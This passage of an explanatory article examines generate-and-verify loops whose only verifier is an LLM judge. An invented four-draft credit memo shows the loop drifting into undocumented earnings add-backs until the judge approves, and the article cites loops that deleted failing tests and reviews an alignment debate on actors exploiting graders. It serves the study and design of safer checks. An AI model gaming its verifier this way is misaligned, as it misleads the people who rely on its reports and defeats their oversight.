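# When an LLM judge is a loop's only verifier: Goodhart's law, with credit assessment as the example

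## What are the loop, the judge and the credit memo?

A generate-and-verify loop is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a draft and a verifier accepts or rejects it. After each rejection, the model writes another draft, often with the verifier's comments in its prompt. The model that writes the drafts is called the generator. The verifier can be ordinary code or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score the draft or decide whether to accept it.

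When an LLM judge is the only verifier, the loop ends when the judge approves the work, even if the work isn't good. Economists encountered a version of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in the 1970s. Credit assessment, the work a bank does before it lends to a company, is a convenient example because a loan paper mixes arithmetic that anyone can redo with judgments that no calculation can settle.

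### One pass of the loop

Suppose the task is a ten-page report on a company. The program gives the generator its instructions and the source documents, and the generator writes a draft. The program then passes the draft to the verifier, which accepts it, rejects it, or returns a score that the program compares with a pass mark. A rejection usually comes with comments, for example that the risk section leaves out the company's dependence on one customer. The program pastes the comments and the old draft into the generator's next prompt, the generator redrafts, and the verifier checks the new version. Only the generator's prompt changes from round to round, while the generator stays the same.

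The loop can stop when the judge accepts a draft, but a draft may never pass, so designers also limit the rounds or spending and often check for rounds without progress. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, defines such a loop by five parts (a trigger, a goal, an execution phase, a verification and a stopping rule) plus a memory that persists on disk. Each run should end in a named state: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. Running out of budget never counts as success. Because a loop in which nothing challenges the agent's work "is an agent agreeing with itself", Macedo argues that the hard part is designing the check rather than the instructions.

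The design spread quickly among programmers in mid-2026. Macedo reports that in June a call to stop prompting coding agents and instead design the loops that prompt them reached several million viewers in a day. By July IBM had published an explainer, *What is loop engineering?*, in which Belcic and Stryker (2026) wrote that loops underpin many coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and IBM's own Bob. They recommended using a separate agent to check the first agent's work. IBM is selling a product, so the page is better evidence that vendors treat the design as standard than that it works well.

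### Code and judges as verifiers

A deterministic verifier is fixed code that returns the same verdict for the same facts. It might recompute a sum, look up a name in a register or compare two dates. Software work comes with plenty of these ready-made: a test suite, for instance, runs a program on set inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. Belcic and Stryker contrast the instruction "make my website load faster", which gives a loop no clear place to stop, with an instruction to iterate until the code passes all its unit tests and satisfies the requirements. (Only the first half of that is deterministic. Whether code satisfies a request can easily be a matter of opinion.)

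An LLM judge works from a prompt. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe it as a function with up to four inputs and three outputs, which in words is:

(verdict, explanation, feedback) = judge(type, criteria, item, references)

The item is the text being evaluated. The type determines whether the judge scores one text, compares two, or ranks a list. The criteria, usually called the rubric, are a written list of what to look for. In a loop, the stop rule uses the verdict, and the feedback goes back to the generator.

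A judge can work with or without a reference, which is a correct answer to compare the draft with. A reference-free judge has only the draft and perhaps the source documents. Loops that write new documents normally have to use a reference-free judge, because anyone who already had the correct document wouldn't need the loop. Li and colleagues warn that satisfactory reference-free evaluation is hard to get in domains where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They also note that a judge's scores can conflict with its own comparisons. For example, it may give one text a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly.

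*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prints the judge prompt it used on customer-service conversations, including the rubric. The judge receives the service agent's instructions, the scenario's goal and success criteria, the available tools and the full conversation. It scores several dimensions separately from 1 to 5, including whether the agent followed the prescribed steps in the right order. Where possible, it also receives evidence about tool use from a rule-based checker. One design can therefore use both kinds of verifier, with code establishing which tools the agent called and the judge deciding whether the customer got the help they needed.

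The main reason to use an LLM judge is that prose has no test suite. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, and Li and colleagues point out that they often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human graders can assess these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can apply any written criteria to any number of drafts and explain its verdicts. For much of what goes into a report, there is no obvious substitute.

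Macedo made a rough count of how often designers rely on LLM judges by going through a public catalogue of fifty loops and recording by hand the main form of verification in each. Twenty-five relied on deterministic checks such as an assertion or an exit code, and ten more on fixed rules such as a schema. Three waited for results from the field, one depended on a human, and eleven (22%) relied mainly on an LLM judge. Most of those eleven kept the judge separate from the generator. The count is one person's reading of one catalogue, which isn't a random sample. The loops also come from a practice that developed around coding agents, where tests are easy to run. Loops that write documents probably rely on judges more, though we can't confirm that from this catalogue.

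### Goodhart's law, goals and proxies

The goal is what the user wants, and the proxy is the signal the loop uses in its place. For a loop that writes reports, the goal is a correct and useful report. If the only verifier is an LLM judge, the proxy is the judge's verdict.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone makes the measure the target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that the quantity of money has long moved together with spending, and try to steer spending by restricting money. Lenders and borrowers then have a reason to find forms of credit that the official count leaves out, and the old relationship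 breaks down. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Neither version of the law requires the measure to have been bad to begin with. A judge could agree with experts on ordinary drafts and still make a poor target, and testing it on those drafts wouldn't reveal the problem. A loop puts pressure on the verdict in much the sense Goodhart meant, because it keeps redrafting until the verdict is favourable, so its drafts may drift towards whatever the judge approves. But the law is an adage about a tendency, so how far and how fast a given loop drifts has to be measured.

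### What a credit memo does

A credit memo sets out a borrower's finances and risks and recommends for or against a loan. *Writing Effective Credit Memos & Loan Narratives*, the outline of a training webinar, describes it as the basis for the initial decision and for later changes and renewals. The people who approve the loan may know the borrower mostly through the memo.

Much of the memo's content is prescribed. SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026) is a notice covering small loans under the US Small Business Administration's main programme for guaranteeing bank loans to small firms. It requires the lender's memo to summarise the business, its ownership and the request, explain why credit isn't available elsewhere, and analyse credit history and ability to repay. The memo must also cover matters such as collateral and pending litigation. For larger commercial loans, FDIC's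 *Commercial and Industrial Lending*, a module for US bank examiners, adds the management's background, the competitive environment, the industry outlook and the borrower's business strategy. Some of this content is arithmetic, but a lot of it is an analyst's written opinion about the future.

Researchers have already used language models for both parts. *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (2025) presents two systems of LLM agents that analyse non-financial information about corporate borrowers and write reports on it. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) evaluates a system that produces seventeen corporate and investment banking documents, five of which are credit papers, including two annual credit reviews and a credit-committee paper for a green loan. LLM judges grade the slide decks in groups of three to five and are not told which round a deck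 came from. The system keeps at least some figures separate from the prose. For example, it records a debt ratio of 2.99 with its formula and sources, and the sentence on the slide contains a placeholder for the number.

The figure that matters most for the example below is the debt service coverage ratio, or DSCR. It compares what a company earns in a year with what it must pay its lenders in that year:

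DSCR = EBITDA / (principal due + interest due)

EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is profit before subtracting borrowing costs, tax, and the accounting charges that spread the price of machinery and other assets over their useful lives. *Debt service coverage ratio*, a guide from the Business Development Bank of Canada, explains that at a ratio of 1, all of the EBITDA goes to debt, with nothing left for taxes, let alone reinvestment.

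The DSCR has no single formula. FDIC lists a version that divides net income plus depreciation and amortization by the principal due on long-term debt, and BDC accepts earnings after depreciation as an alternative to EBITDA. So a bank has to choose its definition before anyone can check a memo against it. Code can then recompute the ratio. Corporate Finance Institute's *Debt Service Coverage Ratio* notes that EBITDA is not cash flow, though analysts often use it as a proxy because it is easy to calculate. The DSCR is itself a proxy for whether the bank will get its money back.

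Minimum ratios vary too. The SBA notice sets a floor of 1.10 for small loans, while Corporate Finance Institute reports that most commercial banks want at least 1.25. Coleman Report's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, a trade newsletter, reports that the agency's new rulebook requires 1.25 for a first business acquisition. According to the newsletter, lenders may not use projected post-closing earnings to meet that requirement. The rulebook takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to SBA's *Information notice 5000-880695* (2026).

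An add-back is a cost that the borrower or the analyst puts back into earnings on the grounds that it will not recur. If a company paid 0.2m last year to settle a lawsuit, last year's earnings understate what it can normally earn, and adding the 0.2m back gives a fairer picture. Proskauer's *The Impact of COVID-19 on Adjusted EBITDA*, a law firm's note to lenders, says that credit agreements typically permit add-backs for extraordinary, non-recurring and unusual costs. But people can disagree about which costs are non-recurring, and every add-back raises the ratio.

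Banks have reason to be strict about it. Faria-e-Castro, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *EBITDA Add-backs in Debt Contracting*, studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly, and found that add-backs outside standard accounting rules raised the likelihood of delinquency and default. Their causal claim depends on the argument that 2013 guidance from US regulators increased add-backs for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. Projected earnings have also been unreliable. S&P Global (2022) looked at acquisitions and leveraged buyouts (takeovers funded largely with borrowed money) from 2018 and found that about 70% of the companies missed their EBITDA targets by at least 25% over the next two years. Those deals are very different from an ordinary bank loan to a manufacturer, but borrowers face the same temptation to present earnings generously.

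### An invented borrower

An invented manufacturer asks its bank for a loan of 8.0m over five years at 7.5% interest (the currency doesn't matter). It will repay the principal in five equal yearly instalments of 1.6m. First-year interest is 7.5% of 8.0m, or 0.6m. The application lists no other debt, so total first-year debt service is 2.2m.

The company's audited EBITDA is 2.4m. The bank's policy, also invented, requires a DSCR of at least 1.25 and allows only documented add-backs, meaning costs for which the file holds evidence that they were one-off. This file holds none. The true ratio is therefore:

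DSCR = 2.4 / 2.2 = 1.09

The loan as requested fails policy. The company would need EBITDA of 2.75m to pass, which is 0.35m more than it has. A single add-back of that size would bring the ratio to exactly 1.25, and a memo could describe it in one sentence.

A correct memo reports 1.09 and states that the request falls short. An analyst could still recommend a smaller loan, since earnings of 2.4m would support about 6.98m on the same terms. The memo will also discuss the order book, the management and the state of the industry, but that discussion, good or bad, doesn't change the ratio. The goal of a loop that drafts this memo is a document whose figures and recommendation follow from the file and the bank's policy. If an LLM judge is the loop's only verifier, the proxy for that goal is whether the judge finds the memo acceptable.

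## How does a loop come to serve its judge instead of its goal?

Suppose the bank puts the manufacturer's application through a loop whose only verifier is an LLM judge. The judge sees the draft memo, the application file and a rubric with four questions that a sensible credit officer could have written. Does the memo weigh each risk against its mitigants (facts that make the risk less serious)? Does it apply the bank's policy? Does it explain any adjustment to earnings? Does the recommendation follow from the analysis?

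### One memo, four drafts

Draft 1 is correct. It calculates a DSCR of 1.09 from EBITDA of 2.4m and debt service of 2.2m, notes that policy requires 1.25, and recommends declining the loan. The judge rejects it for saying too little about mitigants. That is a fair comment on the prose, but the figures and the recommendation already follow from the file and the policy, so further drafts can improve only the discussion.

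Draft 2 adds mitigants from the file, presenting a nine-year relationship with the main customer, an experienced finance director and a full order book as offsetting the low ratio. The DSCR is still 1.09 and the memo still recommends declining, so the change hasn't harmed the goal, and a human reader might even prefer this version. The judge drops its complaint about mitigants but now objects that the recommendation fits poorly with the strengths the memo describes, and that the memo barely covers how policy treats earnings.

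In response, draft 3 uses policy terms. It describes 2.4m as a "reported" figure that understates "normalised" earnings, describes the loan as "within risk appetite", and recommends approval with conditions. The ratio is still 1.09, below the minimum, so the recommendation is now wrong. The judge gives the draft credit for linking more closely to policy but marks it as missing a figure for normalised earnings.

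Draft 4 does that. Last year the company spent 0.35m on moving a production line and 0.25m on consultants, and the memo adds both back, which brings EBITDA to 3.0m:

DSCR = 3.0 / 2.2 = 1.36

The memo recommends approval, and the judge accepts it because every adjustment now has an explanation. But the file contains no evidence that either cost was a one-off, so policy excludes both add-backs and the true ratio is still 1.09. A reader of the memo would think the company has 0.8m left after paying its lenders, when it actually has 0.2m, before tax and replacing any machinery.

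The generator followed the comments in its prompt and the judge applied its rubric, with no intent to deceive. The two costs are real, and analysts do add back costs of that kind. The loop came to serve its judge instead of its goal because the rubric differed slightly from the policy. The judge checked whether the memo *explained* its adjustments, but the policy requires the file to *document* them.

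A good judge might well have caught the add-backs. But the loop would then have continued with a comment that the add-backs needed better support, and the next draft would have been another chance to get them past the judge. The judge has to catch the problem in every round, because the loop ends the first time the judge misses it.

### How the verdict steers the drafts

The run mixes several processes that a designer can separate, and they call for different remedies.

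The simplest way is through selection among drafts, which works even if the judge never writes a comment. Suppose the generator writes ten memos of equal merit and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The scores will still differ because each reflects merit plus some error, so the winner is the memo with the most favourable error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A loop that stops at the first accepted draft does something similar, discarding drafts until one passes on merit or through an error in its favour. Real drafts differ in merit, so selection also picks up real improvements, and the balance between merit and error depends on the judge's error rates.

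*Loop Engineering*, a practitioner's essay on the new coding loops, calls a loop a "Goodhart amplifier" for this reason. It describes loops that deleted a failing test to make the tests pass, and loops that drifted, under an LLM judge, towards authoritative-sounding prose, which is easier to produce than correct work. These examples are recollections from practice, and the essay gives no data to support them.

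The judge's comments steer the loop more strongly than selection does because they don't depend on a draft the judge prefers turning up by chance. When a comment identifies a missing feature, the generator can write that feature in whether or not the file supports it. If a memo is thin on mitigants, the generator can look for a new fact, but it can always redescribe an old one instead. The judge also comments mostly on what it found lacking. Draft 1's ratio was right and drew no comment, so the next prompt contained no instruction to keep it.

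*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model, which assists or supervises it, when it has an incentive to, for instance because the helper directly provides its training signal. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. The essay is about training, which changes a model's weights, whereas a loop changes only the prompt. But the prompt also affects what the generator writes next, so the warning plausibly carries over. The essay also ties the danger to the main system's abilities, including the computing resources it has for developing an exploit. In a loop, a high limit on rounds is one such resource.

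Shared blind spots, by contrast, can let an error through without any redrafting. If the generator and the judge are the same model, or were trained on much the same text, the judge may miss errors that the generator tends to make. For example, both might treat 3.0m as an ordinary adjusted figure. Redrafting won't remove this error, because the judge won't point it out.

*Loop Engineering* ranks checkers by how little they share with the generator. A deterministic check ranks first because it shares nothing. Next comes a model from a different family with a fresh context, then the same model with a fresh context containing only the specification and the finished work. The same model continuing the same conversation doesn't count as a checker. The essay also advises showing the checker objective results before any prose, and the generator's own explanation last, if at all. This ranking is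 one engineer's judgment, though a sensible one. It implies that the separate checking agent IBM's explainer recommended would help only modestly if it ran on the same model as the generator.

Lastly, accepted memos can become examples. A bank might keep them in the loop's memory as models for the next case. Once draft 4 is in the store, the next borrower's *first* draft may already contain undocumented add-backs, and the judge may accept it at once. The bank's logs would then show fewer rounds per memo and more acceptances at the first attempt, just as they would if the system were improving. If the bank goes on to fine-tune the generator on accepted memos, the pattern enters the model's weights, and the comparison with training becomes literal. Cutting the number of rounds would not prevent this, because the add-backs are already in the first draft.

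### Why repayment can't be the verifier

A bank eventually finds out whether its loans were good. Repayment is much closer to what the bank cares about than anyone's opinion of a memo, so it would be a natural test to use instead of the judge.

The loop can't use repayment to judge its drafts. The manufacturer's loan runs for five years, and the loop needs a verdict before it can write the next draft. Repayment also couldn't rank the drafts against each other, because the run above produced four drafts for a single loan. If the bank declines the loan, as it should, there is no repayment to observe.

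Even over many loans, outcomes are a weak signal of memo quality, because most borrowers repay. As an invented example, suppose 2% of loans default when their memos come from a sound process, and 4% when they come from a loop that overstates borrowers' creditworthiness. The bank learns almost nothing from one repaid loan, since the chance of repayment was 98% under the sound process and 96% under the loop. Even a default only doubles the odds that the memo came from the loop.

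A standard approximation gives the number of loans the bank would need in each group to tell the two rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)²

n = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The bracket adds the random variation of a single loan in each group. The denominator is the squared gap between the rates, so small gaps take many loans to detect. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 loans per group.

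A bank that made 200 such loans a year would need more than eleven years to fill two groups of 1,140, and would then have to wait for the last loans to be repaid or default. By then it would surely have replaced both the generator and the judge, probably more than once.

A loop can't use repayment records to decide whether to accept the current draft, but the records are still useful in bulk. Lenders use them to build statistical scores from thousands of past loans, and a bank could use them to audit the loop years later.

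### Does a loop search for its judge's mistakes?

In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, debated a more general version of this problem. They considered a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor's real aim is a high score, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. A plan that fools the grader serves that aim as well as a good plan with the same score, and better if it scores higher.

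In one illustration, one schoolchild wants to work hard, and another wants his mother to *judge* that he is working hard. While they are young they behave much the same, because the easiest way to look hard-working is to work. As the second child gets cleverer and learns more about his mother, he finds ways to raise her opinion of him without working, and he has every reason to use them. The first child may come across the same tricks, but they don't help him work hard.

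Proponents conclude that a capable actor searching a large enough space of plans will find the grader's errors, however simple the underlying goal, so designers should abandon the arrangement instead of trying to perfect the grader. They don't think it helps much that checking is usually easier than doing, because that advantage can vanish when the actor knows how the grader works and shapes its plans accordingly. They also doubt that it helps to accept any plan above a high threshold, as a loop with a pass mark does, instead of insisting on the best one, since many bad plans might clear the threshold too.

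Critics made several replies:

- **The alternative has the same weakness.** Designers who try to give a system the goal directly can also get it slightly wrong. A system rewarded for making diamonds, by people who sometimes mistake pictures for the real thing, may end up valuing pictures of diamonds. Proponents answer that the direct approach needs one thing to go right, while the grader design also needs a grader that holds up against whatever the actor can think of. The critics weren't persuaded that this settles which is safer, since it depends on the size of the errors.
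- **A grader doesn't have to be perfect.** It has to be good enough that the particular actor it faces can't exploit the errors that remain.
- **The argument is strongest against simple graders that never change.** Designers can update a grader, have it mark down plans that look suspicious, and limit how widely the actor searches.

A credit loop only partly fits this argument, which is explicitly about an actor whose own aim is the score. The argument doesn't cover someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them and picks the one that sounds best. The generator in the four-draft run is closer to that person than to the scheming schoolchild, because its prompt asks for a good memo and it writes four drafts, not millions. So the strong conclusion, that exploitation is close to inevitable, doesn't apply to an ordinary loop.

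But the loop as a whole stops only on the verdict. The program does a crude search for the judge's errors by discarding whatever the judge rejects and passing on the reasons, so the generator doesn't need to look for them itself. Proponents of the original argument accept that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees, and that it is small when choosing among a few options. In a loop, the problem should grow with the number of drafts, the detail of the comments and the generator's ability to act on them. We therefore expect some drift toward satisfying the judge, but not the guaranteed disaster that the original argument claims for very capable actors.

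Some common design choices make a loop more likely to serve its judge instead of its goal. Many designers paste the judge's rubric into the generator's prompt, or tell the generator to revise until the score reaches 9 out of 10. Both amount to an instruction to satisfy the judge, and a capable model may then reason about what the judge will approve of. Several rounds of comments have a similar but milder effect, because each round shows the generator more of the judge's preferences.

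The reply about imperfect graders seems the most useful one for someone building a loop. It replaces a debate about all possible plans with a question that an experiment can answer, which is whether a particular judge stays reliable against a particular generator over a given number of rounds. A bank could test this by checking accepted memos against the file.

### What checks published credit systems

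The four-draft run is invented. The reasons to expect something like it in credit work are the mechanism itself and experiments in other domains. Two published credit systems use language models to check credit decisions, but they differ in what determines the final decision. Neither sends a memo back for redrafting until a judge accepts it.

*MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit system built almost entirely out of LLM agents. One layer of agents organises the applicant's data and derives measures such as debt relative to income. A second layer assesses risks and rewards in parallel. A further layer weighs the two sides, and a final agent approves or rejects the application. The paper describes later layers as validating earlier ones, but it doesn't describe any fixed code that checks the agents' work. The only outside check is the experiment, which compares the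 final decisions with a dataset's labels of applicants as good or bad credit risks. These labels serve as a hidden audit check, a test of correctness that no part of the system sees and that never influences it.

On 200 applicants from a version of the German Credit Dataset, the best configuration reached 60% accuracy, against 45.5% for a single prompt to GPT-4o. A flat arrangement, with all the agents on one level, reached 46%. Jajoo and colleagues conclude that the layered design significantly outperforms the alternatives, and the layers do seem to correct some errors.

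A rule that approved every applicant would have been more accurate than the system. The paper reports that 83.33% of the good risks won approval and that 65.48% of the approved applicants were good risks. Together with the 60% accuracy, those percentages imply that the sample held 132 good risks and 68 bad ones, and that the system approved 110 of the good risks and 58 of the bad ones. Approving everyone would have scored 66%. On the paper's second dataset, of 2,690 applicants, the system scored 66.67%, and the same arithmetic gives about 81% for approving everyone.

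This shows that several layers of models reviewing one another can produce confident, well-explained decisions and still approve most of the bad risks. The system could not have detected this without the labels. This result isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because the system decides each case once and nobody optimises against its verdict.

In the paper's bias tests, Jajoo and colleagues changed only the stated gender of 115 applicants, from male to female, and the decision changed in 14 cases. So the verdict responds to at least one feature that should not affect it. A loop that redrafted an applicant's description until the system approved could in principle find and exploit such sensitivities by trial and error, without anyone planning it.

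The other design, for household loans, comes from the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit bureau Experian. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes* (Quirini, Guerra and Mariani) leaves the decision to a conventional system. A statistical score built on past loan performance estimates the chance of default. Other measures, such as debt relative to income, test affordability, and fixed rules flag trouble in the applicant's record. The system also estimates the loan's expected profit, then approves the loan, rejects it or refers it to a person.

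The language model runs only after that. It retrieves passages from regulations and from the bank's policies, checks whether the decision is consistent with them, and writes an explanation. In the paper's example, an applicant's instalments would take 33% of income and the bank would expect to lose 640 euros on the loan, so the explanation is that the request fails the policy's thresholds. If the model can't find enough material to support an answer, it abstains and passes the case to a human reviewer.

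Better wording in the explanation won't turn a rejection into an approval in this arrangement, although an analyst who trusts a misleading explanation may make a worse decision on a referred case. The arrangement is close to the safer one in the 2023 essay on helper models, where the main system's goal doesn't depend on the helper's output. However, Quirini and colleagues report no test results, so their claims about reliability and resistance to invented facts are based only on the design.

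They also propose a next step. Information currently flows only from the scoring system to the language model. Under the proposal, the bank would also re-examine the scoring system's rules, thresholds and choice of data when the model flags recurring mismatches. That could be useful if people investigate each mismatch and test every change against repayment records. If the bank instead adjusted its thresholds until the model stopped flagging mismatches, the model's approval would become the target for the whole lending policy.

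## How much does repeated judging raise approval, and how much of it is real?

In the four-draft run, the judge rejected two correct memos and a wrong one before it accepted draft 4. How often a loop ends like that depends on the generator and on the judge's two acceptance rates. Let q be the share of the generator's drafts that are correct, meaning the figures and recommendation follow from the file and the policy. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct drafts it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong drafts it accepts.

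### A single verdict

An accepted draft is either correct or wrong, so the share of drafts that the judge accepts, p, is the sum of two parts:

p = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Only the first part is worth having, so the accuracy among accepted drafts is:

accuracy = q × TPR / p

The judge-truth gap is the share of drafts the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Subtracting q from p gives:

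p − q = (1 − q) × FPR − q × (1 − TPR)

With invented but unremarkable values of q = 0.6, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3, 60 of 100 memos are correct. The judge accepts 54 of these and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted memos, 82% are correct. The gap between the approval rate (66%) and the share of all memos that are correct (60%) is 6 points.

The gap is at most 1 − q, or 40 points here, which it reaches only if the judge accepts every memo. A small gap doesn't mean the judge makes few errors, because wrongly accepted memos offset wrongly rejected ones. If the TPR were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the judge would accept 60 memos out of 100 and the gap would be zero, but one in five accepted memos would still be wrong.

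Accuracy is easier to reason about as odds, the number of correct accepted drafts for each wrong one:

odds = q / (1 − q) × TPR / FPR

The judge affects the accuracy of accepted drafts only by multiplying the generator's own odds of being correct by TPR/FPR. In the example, this gives 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or 54 correct drafts to 12 incorrect ones. If the FPR is zero, every accepted draft is correct, however weak the generator is. Fixed code can achieve a zero FPR for properties it can check exactly.

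### Blind retries

Now let the program discard each rejected memo and ask for a new one, without passing on any comments. Assume for the moment that the tries are independent and that q, TPR and FPR stay the same. The chance that the judge has accepted something within N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A memo accepted on the fifth try came from the same pool as one accepted on the first, so it is correct with the same probability. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, puts the two together:

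share of files ending with a correct accepted memo = (q × TPR / p) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The table applies this to the example and to a hard file, where q is only 0.1 and the judge is the same.

| | Tries allowed | Correct memo accepted | Wrong memo accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6 | 1 | 54% | 12% | 34% |
| q = 0.6 | 5 | 81% | 18% | 0.5% |
| q = 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 27% | 64% |
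| q = 0.1 | 10 | 25% | 74% | 1% |

With q = 0.6, going from one try to five raises approval by 33 points, and 82% of that rise is real. Retrying doesn't lower accuracy among accepted memos, but it turns nearly all the rejections into acceptances, and a bank would have passed those rejected files to a person.

The same loop is close to useless on the hard file. It accepts a memo within ten tries 99% of the time, but the accepted memo is right only 25% of the time. A designer who looked only at completion rates would see no difference between the two cases.

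More attempts don't change this, because the accuracy term in the formula doesn't contain N. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that running a cheap, weak model many times to save money can't always match a strong model's accuracy. If the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's *accepted* answers are, no number of retries will close the gap.

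### Where independence fails

The result that retries leave accuracy unchanged does not hold when files differ in difficulty, as real files do. Suppose two-thirds of the bank's files are easy, with q = 0.85, and one-third are hard, with q = 0.1. The average is still 0.6, so one try gives the figures in the first row of the table. But the files that get another try are mostly hard. Hard files are 33% of the total, 63% of those the judge has rejected once, and 98% of those it has rejected four times.

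So the later a memo passes, the less it is worth. Of the memos accepted on the first try, 82% are correct, against 65% on the second and 27% on the fifth. With a limit of five tries, 26% of files end with an accepted wrong memo instead of the 18% in the table, and only a little over half of the extra approvals are real. (The number of rounds a memo took is therefore useful information, and a loop that hands over only the accepted draft throws it away.)

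Published measurements show the same pattern. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model is correct in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Stroebl and colleagues had models write short programs, used a benchmark's standard tests as the verifier, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. Although each try was independent, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of tries, because the easy tasks were finished within a few attempts, leaving the harder ones for later tries.

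Stroebl and colleagues also penalized errors, so that a correct program earned 1 point, an unfinished task earned 0, and a wrong program that passed lost some multiple of 1 point. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with computing free. The results for the mixed bank are similar. If an accepted wrong memo loses as much as a correct one gains, the best limit is two tries. If it loses four times as much, the best limit is one try, and above 4.5 times the bank shouldn't run the loop at all. Stroebl and colleagues caution that errors accumulated slowly for some models, which made the best limit much higher, and that they couldn't explain the difference.

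The judge's errors can also be correlated. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, so asking again mostly repeats the mistake. Polling several judges improves accuracy only if it raises the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones (TPR/FPR). On the mathematics problems, a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges didn't help, because it multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and by 1.03 for correct ones. On a set of science questions, the same vote did help, cutting the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

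Dependence doesn't always add wrong approvals. If a generator writes the same wrong memo every time and the judge always rejects it, the loop exhausts its budget without a wrong approval. Wrong approvals get added when the memo varies slightly between attempts and one version eventually passes.

### What comments do to the judge's error rate

When a loop passes the judge's comments to the generator, the attempts are no longer independent. This is deliberate, because the comments are meant to raise q, and they may often do so. They can also raise the FPR, because the generator can use them to write wrong memos that avoid the judge's objections.

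Suppose the comments leave q at 0.6 and the TPR at 0.9 but raise the FPR from 0.3 to 0.9. The judge now accepts 90% of memos, and 60% of those it accepts are correct, the same share as with no judge. Approval has risen by 24 points even though no more of the memos are correct than before.

A rise in the acceptance rate from 66% to 90% could mean either that the loop has learned to write flawless memos or that its judge has stopped working. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 would also accept 90% of the memos from a perfect generator (q = 1), so telling the two cases apart takes a hidden audit check.

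Between these extremes is a break-even point, where accepted memos stay 82% accurate because the odds stay at 4.5. If comments double the FPR to 0.6, they must also raise q from 0.6 to 0.75 to break even. The comments behind draft 4 raised the FPR and lowered q.

Replacing the generator can also change the FPR. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass a fixed set of tests more often than wrong programs from weaker ones. Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so the share of passing programs that are wrong may still be lower, but error rates that a bank measured with last year's generator won't apply to the new one.

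### When the judge gives a score

Many judges return a score instead of a verdict. The simplest way to use the score is to produce n drafts and keep the one that scores highest, which is called best-of-n. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus an error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Selection then favours high quality and high error equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's lead over the average draft.

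The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 16 drafts scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 points above the average draft. Only half of that gain, 1.25 points, is quality, and the rest is error. A perfect judge would pick a draft 1.77 points better than average. With 100 drafts, the score gain is 3.55 points and the quality gain is 1.77, still half.

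When the variances differ, the real share of the gain is:

real share = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the variance of a judge's errors is three times the variance of quality, quality rises only a quarter as much as the scores do. But quality always rises with n in this model.

That comfort depends on the error having the same spread for good and bad drafts. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers score μc on average with standard deviation σc, and wrong ones μw with standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates, because with many drafts the spread matters more than the average.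 The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2 × (σw − σc)²)]

For a one-point lead and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is e², or about 7 drafts. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it is about 3,000. The formula approximates the n at which the highest-scoring correct and wrong drafts score the same, which is not exactly the best n. Even so, it suggests that credit memos may be a problem. It seems plausible that wrong memos vary more in how persuasive they are, because a correct memo has to use the earnings in the file, while a wrong one can use whatever figure reads best.

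### Errors with heavy tails

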